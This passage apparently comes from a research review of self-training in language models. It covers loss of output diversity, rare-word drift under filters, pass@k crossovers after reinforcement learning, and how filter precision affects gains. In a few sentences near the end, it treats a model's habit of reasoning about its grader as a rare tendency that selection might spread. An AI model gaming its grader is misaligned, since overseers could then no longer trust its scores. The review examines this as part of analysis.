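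- how often the final answers disagreed, and
- the KL divergence between the copies' answers.

By these measures, variety held steady or rose with several copies of the model. A single model did worse, and by some of the measures it lost much of its variety.

These measures compare answers from different copies, so they do not show that any one copy stayed varied. A toy model by Subramaniam and colleagues suggests that each copy narrows, because training reinforces what it already does well. In the model, a copy divides its skill among three topics, and each round multiplies each skill S by 1 + S, then rescales the skills to total 1. If a copy starts with skills of 40%, 30% and 30%, its best topic accounts for 56% of its skill after five rounds and 89% after ten. The group still stays varied if different copies specialize in different topics. A rare behavior could likewise take hold in one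 copy and vanish from the others.

Methods of making the copies differ that use less compute did not work as well. Raising a single model's sampling temperature to 2 gave lower accuracy. Giving copies of Llama 3 different identity labels in their prompts gave 50.8%, compared with 57.4% for one round of separate training. The drawback of separate training is the compute needed to train and run several models.

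In a longer experiment, models used fewer strategies as their performance improved. *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) tracked three series of 13 models, with every version fine-tuned from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The models wrote code to free storage space in simulated computer networks, and the filter kept attempts that gained space. All three series used the same procedure for the first five versions. After that, one trained on all its earlier data, another on its three latest datasets, and the third on the three datasets with the best results.

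| Training data from version 6 | Space freed, version 1 | Version 5 | Version 10 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier datasets | 3.1% | 12.8% | 17.1% | 16.6% |
| Three latest | 3.4% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| Three best | 4.3% | 8.9% | 11.6% | 5.7% |

Dodgson and colleagues report that strategies clustered more tightly as performance improved, and that the models merged or dropped far more strategies than they added. Their main evidence is maps of the strategies in the first and last versions. They attribute the third series' late collapse to training data that mixed strategies from different periods. These strategies worked separately but not together. If they are right, the problem there was too much variety. But each series ran only once, and the three had already diverged by version 5 under identical procedures, so luck may explain much of the final difference.

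### Rare words under different filters

Words are easier to count than strategies. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tracked rare words through repeated training on a model's own output. The simplest models predicted each word from the two before it. The first model learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of a book, and each later model learned from the same amount of text, usually all written by the previous model. Le counted how many rare words, meaning those outside the book's 1,000 most common, remained in the training text after 12 rounds, relative to the start. The results below are for Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human text, so a smaller increase is better.

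| Training text in each round | Rare words remaining | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered output | 20% | 7.7 |
| A random half of the output | 20% | 7.7 |
| The half most likely under the model itself | 24% | 7.9 |
| The half most likely under a reference model | 2% | 11.2 |
| The half most similar to human phrases | 3% | 107.5 |
| The half that favors rare words | 56% | 12.3 |
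| Half output, half new human text | 86% | 1.3 |
| All text from every round so far | 100% | 1.3 |

Without a filter, almost all the loss of rare words came from random drift. Using only word frequencies, the Wright-Fisher model predicted the share of rare words remaining in each round to within three percentage points. Favoring rare words preserved more of them, but it also preserved the errors around them.

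Le repeated the test with OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, starting each round's training from the original weights. After ten rounds, the model retained 59% of rare words, compared with the 33% expected from drift. Le attributes this to the original weights, which kept resupplying words that had disappeared from the training text. Filtering could overcome this protection. When each round kept the half of the output to which the model assigned the highest probability, only 5% of rare words remained, compared with 57% when each round kept a random half. The likelihood filter also left 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940 for the random half.

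None of these filters checked whether an answer was correct, so the figures don't apply directly to filters based on tests or known answers. They are more relevant when a language model is the judge. If the judge tends to select familiar-sounding text, an unusual approach could have a selection ratio below 1 even if it is correct more often.

Le also compared refitting with continued training, in runs where 30% of each training set was new human text. On recent research abstracts, continued training made models worse at predicting rare words than refitting did. On facts invented for the experiment, accuracy was 65% with continued training and 19% with refitting. Refitting seems to preserve what the original model knew, and continued training to preserve what it has learned since.

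### Remedies and what they preserve

Keeping all past data preserved every rare word in Le's test, but it also slows the spread of a useful new behavior. Removing duplicates has a more limited effect. If nine of ten kept solutions are identical, it leaves one copy of that solution and the tenth, so the two have equal weight. But it compares the wording of solutions, and it did not keep trace diversity rising in the experiment by Havrilla and colleagues. Removing solutions with repeated traces would target reasoning more directly.

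An archive of earlier ideas doesn't always keep outputs varied. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a model proposed templates for creating its own training data. By the fourth iteration, the templates had converged on a few formats, with or without an archive of past templates. Without the archive, the similarity of their text rose from 0.79 to about 0.92. The top two templates in the archive never changed, so the model may have found few new ideas there.

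Using several models helps more as the number of rounds grows. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes an experiment that divided a fixed amount of data among different numbers of models, then trained them on their collective output. One or two models did well at first but deteriorated quickly. Sixteen models started poorly, because each had little data, and then improved. Four models had the lowest average perplexity over ten rounds, but the best number of models was higher in longer runs.

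The most direct remedy is to ask the model for different approaches before sampling solutions. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, had a 4-billion-parameter model propose several ways to solve a programming problem, either as a list or as paths through a tree of decisions. The model then followed each proposal in a separate attempt, writing as if it had thought of the approach itself. They tested this on 1,833 problems that the model had solved at most twice in 64 ordinary attempts. With four attempts per problem, the tree method solved 155, compared with 42 for ordinary sampling and 60 for ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.5.

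Training on the correct solutions made the model itself more varied. On hard problems from other collections, its pass@64 was 15.5% with the tree and 17.5% with the list, compared with 5.2% after training on ordinary samples. Training only on failed attempts from the varied approaches still gave 12.8% and 14.8%. Gurung and colleagues trained on one batch of samples, so they did not test whether the variety would last over many rounds.

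Such a list could replace several rounds of selection for a rare behavior. An approach that normally appears once in a thousand attempts would make up a quarter of them if it were one of four proposals. Filtering with w = 5 would take between three and four rounds to reach the same share. But the model has to recognize the behavior as an approach to the problem, so it might propose testing small examples and would be less likely to list a habit of thinking about the grader.

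## What pass@k shows about gains from self-training

After self-training, a model can score higher at pass@1 but lower at pass@64, meaning that it succeeds on more of its attempts but solves fewer of the problems within 64 attempts. The pass@k curves of the original and trained models then cross, with the trained model ahead at small k and the original ahead at large k. Researchers disagree about how common these crossovers are and what causes them. The dispute matters for rare behaviors because a correct solution that becomes rarer during training looks like direct evidence that self-training removes whatever is uncommon.

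### How the curves cross

Suppose training raises the success rate per attempt from 30% to 90% on half the problems and lowers it from 2% to 0.2% on the other half.

| Attempts per problem, k | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 6 | 49.8% | 50.6% |
| 7 | 52.5% | 50.7% |
| 64 | 86% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 93% |

Pass@1 nearly triples because the success rate rises by 60 percentage points on the easier half and falls by only 1.8 points on the harder half. Both models succeed on the easier half within a handful of tries, so at larger k, pass@k depends on the harder half, where the original model is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt. At a thousand attempts the gap shrinks again, because the trained model still succeeds on the harder half 0.2% of the time. A crossover at k = 64 therefore shows that some solutions became rarer, but it doesn't show that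 the model can no longer find them.

The odds recursion doesn't explain the loss on the harder half. If a filter accepts only correct answers, selection on a problem can't lower the success rate on that problem. A fall from 2% to 0.2% has to come from drift, from habits the model learned on other problems, or from retraining that favors common answers.

### Three generations of a program writer

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) looked for a crossover in a loop close to the simplest form of expert iteration. The model saw two examples of a transformation of text, such as names or dates, and had to write a short program in a small programming language to perform it. The filter was an interpreter that ran each program and required an exact match on the visible examples and on further hidden ones. No larger model or human judged the programs, so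 any new ability would have had to come from the loop itself.

The generator was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three versions. Version 0, the original model in the comparison, had trained on tasks whose programs had at most three parts. Versions 1 and 2 each trained only on correct programs that the previous version wrote for new tasks. Strozzi tested all three on 200 easy tasks, with programs of up to three parts, and 200 hard tasks, with programs of up to four.

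| Tasks | Pass@8, version 0 | Pass@8, version 2 | Pass@64, version 0 | Pass@64, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 46.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | 38.0% | 46.0% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

Version 2 solved more tasks than version 0 with 8 attempts per task, but fewer with 64. Strozzi repeated the procedure in four independent training runs, and in all four, version 0 solved 6 to 13 more easy tasks and 7 to 15 more hard ones at 64 attempts. On easy tasks, the extra 56 attempts raised version 0's score by 22 points but version 2's by only 8.5.

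The gains also got smaller. Averaged over the four runs, pass@8 on easy tasks rose by 7.2 points in the first round of retraining and 1.9 in the next. On hard tasks it rose by 5.1 and then 2.8 points. Strozzi reports that the gain shrank in every run, but in the detailed results for the original run, the number of hard tasks solved rose from 76 to 84 and then to 92, a gain of eight each time.

Strozzi distinguishes two outcomes of such a loop. In amplification, performance improves without accelerating, and the trained model's score at its normal number of attempts stays below the score the original could reach with many more attempts. In compounding, the gains accelerate, or the trained model rises above the original's score at large k. By these definitions, the experiment showed amplification.

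"Compounding" here means acquiring new ability, not growth in a behavior's share from round to round, which can happen whether or not the model gains new ability. Accelerating gains are also an unreliable sign of new ability. In the first filtering example, the gains in the pass rate grew for five rounds only because a behavior the original model already had became more common. Comparing the original and trained models at the same large k, as Strozzi also did, is a better test.

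The training data became more varied while the model's pass@64 fell. The average number of distinct correct programs per solved task in that data rose from 2.79 to 4.05. Judging pass@64 by the variety of the kept samples would therefore have been misleading. The experiment covers one model, one small language and two rounds of retraining, so it can't show what more rounds would do.

### Crossovers after reinforcement learning

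Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had found the same pattern across many models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the originals overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On the mathematics test where they plotted each problem's success rate, training increased the number of problems near 100% and at zero, and reduced the number at 10% or 20%.

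A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems each model could solve. The original model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

Efforts to restore the lost solutions had little success. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original's didn't close the gap. Sampling 32 attempts per prompt during training instead of 8 helped slightly. A weak penalty on distance from the original model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, the opposite of what such a penalty should do.

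Other work supports the view that much of the gain in pass@1 comes from solutions the original model could already find. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small model, always choosing its most probable next word, got wrong before training and right afterward. With 64 random attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29.

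Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got similar gains without training. They drew responses from a sharpened version of the original distribution, in which each complete response has its probability raised to a power above 1 and then rescaled. Their method repeatedly rewrites a response from a random point onward and keeps or rejects the new version based on a comparison of probabilities. Its single-attempt accuracy nearly matched GRPO's on competition mathematics and exceeded it on a programming test. Its pass@k was well above GRPO's. The method never checks whether an answer is correct, so a higher pass@1 doesn't by itself show that successful responses were selected.

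The crossovers are less certain than the early graphs suggested. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested whether a trained model was reliably ahead at some small k and reliably behind at a larger one. Nine public models were tested with the usual limits on response length, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one met this standard, and only narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for testing many models.

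Response length was part of the problem. Original models often write longer answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of their answers, which are then marked wrong. On one set of 1,000 problems, the same pair of models showed no crossover with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a reliable one at 32,000. Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems at the highest limit. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters had reliable crossovers, and two with 7 billion showed no reliable loss. One of the smaller models, DeepScaleR, led its original by 7.6 points at k = 1 and trailed it by 2.0 at k = 128. Narrowing happens in some models but not all, and it was small in these measurements.

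### Why some solutions become rarer

The losses that Yang measured came from a small minority of problems. DeepScaleR failed in all 128 attempts on 33 of the 1,060 problems that the original model had solved at least once, and it solved about a dozen that the original never had. Of the 27 problems that the original solved exactly once in 128 attempts, DeepScaleR never solved 59%, but its success rate on the rest was typically seven times the original's.

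Yang shows that leaving out the 33 problems removes the crossover. At 128 attempts this is bound to happen, because those are the only problems on which the trained model did worse. The trained model's answers to them are more informative. It nearly always finished its answer, so the length limit did not cause the failures, and more than half of its attempts on these problems agreed on the same wrong answer. In about half of the cases, that answer was also the original model's most common mistake.

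Yang's theory explains how two problems with the same starting success rate can end up so far apart. Let p be the success rate on a problem before training and q the rate afterward. For an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a penalty on distance from the original model,

logit(q) = (1/τ)·logit(p) + h + 1/λ,

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, λ is the strength of the penalty, and 1/τ is the power to which training raises the original probabilities. The term h depends on whether correct and incorrect answers are each concentrated on a few responses or spread over many. If 1/τ = 1, then h = 0 and the odds of success rise by the same factor on every problem. This is selection alone, and no problem gets worse.

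If 1/τ is greater than 1, training also favors responses that were already common. Suppose a model gives one correct response 10% of the time, and training squares all the probabilities. The correct response rises to 53% if the other 90% is spread evenly over 90 wrong responses, but falls to 1.2% if the other 90% is a single wrong response. In theory, the reward then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor in both cases. In practice, a model that never samples the correct response to a problem gets no reward on that problem.

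The losses can also be hard to reverse. On nine problems of this kind, Yang gave a trained model the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution and let it continue. It reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts.

### Evidence of gains at large k

The main counterexample is ProRL, a method of prolonged reinforcement learning published in 2025. It trains a model on varied tasks for thousands of steps, penalizes distance from a reference model, and periodically resets that reference. According to Strozzi, ProRL raised pass@k across the whole range of k, and the trained model solved some problems on which the original always failed, including graph-coloring problems larger than any in training.

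One argument for this view, cited in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), is that training often ends after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to find new ways of reasoning. But Yang's other reliable crossover came from the released ProRL model, which was trained for longer. It led its original by 11.4 points at k = 1 and trailed by 2.1 at k = 128. Long training can therefore leave a model with narrower reach on competition mathematics, though this result doesn't rule out new ability on tasks such as graph coloring, where the original may have had much further to go.

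Strozzi also warns against treating a score of zero as proof of inability. In the program-writing task, version 0 seemed unable to solve some types of task when the test included only three to five of each. On larger samples, it solved between 5% and 38% of those types.

Yang trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model with different methods and tested each version on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hard ones. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the original model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems. Those final gaps are within the margin of error, and the crossover was reliable for only one of the four. A version fine-tuned on reference solutions never fell behind, and at 4,096 attempts it solved 24 more problems than the original. The GRPO runs lasted only 100 updates, so the results don't settle the argument about longer training.

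Like reference solutions, the training data behind the clearest gains at large k came from outside the model. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat the original at every k. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, needed only a little outside data. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's reach, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's reasoning for about 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. These results fit the selection model, in which filtering can make a model's existing behaviors more common but can't add ones it never produces.

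Expert iteration has also produced gains without a crossover. In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that a PaLM 2 model trained with ReST-EM beat the original model at every k they tested, usually by the widest margin at k = 1. Its average success rate rose at every level of difficulty, including on problems that the original solved less than a quarter of the time. Retraining from the base model each round and capping the number of solutions per problem may have helped preserve rare solutions. However, a lead that is largest at k = 1 is also consistent with a crossover at some larger, untested k.

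*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) reports larger gains. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote complete video game projects from short descriptions, and a filter kept only those that a game engine launched without errors. Each round retrained the base model on 111 human-provided projects and the model's own accepted ones. The 25 test tasks came from types of game absent from training.

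| Rounds completed | Attempts that launched cleanly | Tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% | 84% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 88% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 42.2% | 100% |

Zhou and colleagues describe this growth as compounding, meaning that each round built on the last. They don't claim new ability in Strozzi's sense. The starting model had failed four tasks in all 32 attempts, but it solved each of them between 3 and 23 times in 512 new attempts. It could already do these tasks, but needed about 25 to 35 attempts to match one attempt by the final model. The table can't show a crossover either, because the starting model can't overtake a model that solves every task.

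The gain depended largely on the filter's precision, the fraction of accepted attempts that were good. A lenient filter that accepted 887 of 888 projects gave no improvement after one round. On programming problems, training on programs that passed every test raised pass@1 from 20.4% to 25.5% and pass@8 from 41.5% to 44.8%. Training on the same number of programs that ran but failed at least one test left pass@1 unchanged and lowered pass@8 to 38.3%. Self-training can therefore reduce the range of problems a model solves in several attempts without improving its accuracy on a single attempt.

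Accuracy suffered more when the filter accepted faulty programs than when it rejected correct ones. Replacing a quarter of the kept programs with faulty ones lowered accuracy by 1.58 points, while hiding three-quarters of the correct programs made almost no difference when the training set stayed the same size.

The selection ratio, w, helps explain this asymmetry. Suppose attempts with a behavior succeed 50% of the time and others succeed 10% of the time, so a perfect filter gives w = 5. A filter that misses three-quarters of successes at random lowers both acceptance rates by the same factor, so w stays at 5. A filter that accepts every success and a fifth of failures has acceptance rates of 60% and 28%, so w falls to 2.1. Missed successes still matter while a behavior is very rare. If a round would otherwise keep eight copies on average, missing three-quarters of them leaves an average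 of two and raises the chance of keeping none from 0.03% to 14%.

### Problem-specific solutions and general tendencies

Falling pass@k fits the view that training mostly redistributes probability among things a model can already do. It also shows that a rare solution can disappear even if it is correct. A one-in-a-thousand behavior isn't necessarily more likely to disappear than to spread, though, because it may have many more chances to be selected than a rare solution does.

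A solution that works on only one problem can be selected only there. If it appears in 0.1% of attempts and the model makes 32 attempts at that problem per round, it has a 3% chance of appearing in a given round. In the other 97% of rounds, it isn't reinforced, and training on other problems can make it rarer. A general tendency, such as testing answers on small examples, can be selected on every problem where it helps. If it also appears in 0.1% of attempts, and the model makes 32 attempts at each of 2,000 problems, it appears 64 times per round on average, and training on one problem can make it more common on the next. The filter isn't applied to test problems, so a solution specific to one of them can't be selected, but a general tendency can spread to them from the training set.

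The loss of problem-specific solutions is therefore only weak evidence against a general tendency spreading. This is an inference, since none of these experiments measured both pass@k and how common a rare general tendency was in the same run.

Two results support it indirectly. In the game experiment, every rejected project that the starting model wrote for the training tasks contained an error that kept the engine from reading its code or settings. Avoiding such errors is useful in any game, and clean launches also became more common in types of game outside the training set. On the hardest of the four tasks described above, the share of attempts that launched cleanly rose from 0.6% to 19%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also attributes most of the gain from short training to formatting, a general habit, although all 29 newly solved problems were already within the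 original model's reach.

Pass@k can also fail to show the spread of a general tendency. Suppose that on every problem, attempts with a behavior pass 50% of the time and other attempts pass 10% of the time. Pass@64 is already 99.9% when 0.1% of attempts show the behavior, so it can hardly rise when that share reaches 94%.

The inference fails if the process that removes rare solutions also acts on general tendencies. Sharpening could do this, because a tendency with a 0.1% share on every problem is the uncommon choice on every problem. As with low-temperature sampling, the tendency might then need a high selection ratio just to keep its share, and training on more problems wouldn't help. Yang's finding that models settled on the original model's most common mistakes suggests that this pressure exists, but doesn't show how strong it would be on a behavior that appears across many problems.

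A tendency may also help only on problems that supply few of the accepted attempts used in training. Suppose 90% of problems are easy and 10% are hard. Attempts that use an elaborate method pass 80% of the time on easy problems and 10% on hard ones, while ordinary attempts pass 90% and 1%. The elaborate method is ten times as successful on hard problems, but its overall selection ratio is 0.9 because most accepted attempts come from easy problems. Unless the model learns to use the method only on hard problems, the method's share will shrink, and solutions to hard problems will disappear with it.

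Some tendencies, such as trying unusual approaches, consist of producing varied attempts, so a model loses them if its attempts all become alike. Reasoning about the grader doesn't depend on variety, since a model could do it in every attempt while giving the same answer each time.

A general tendency can also lose to a better competitor. The answer formats that Zhao and colleagues studied applied to every problem, and reinforcement learning still eliminated most of them. The filter acts on such a tendency in every problem, so the tendency disappears everywhere if its selection ratio is below 1.
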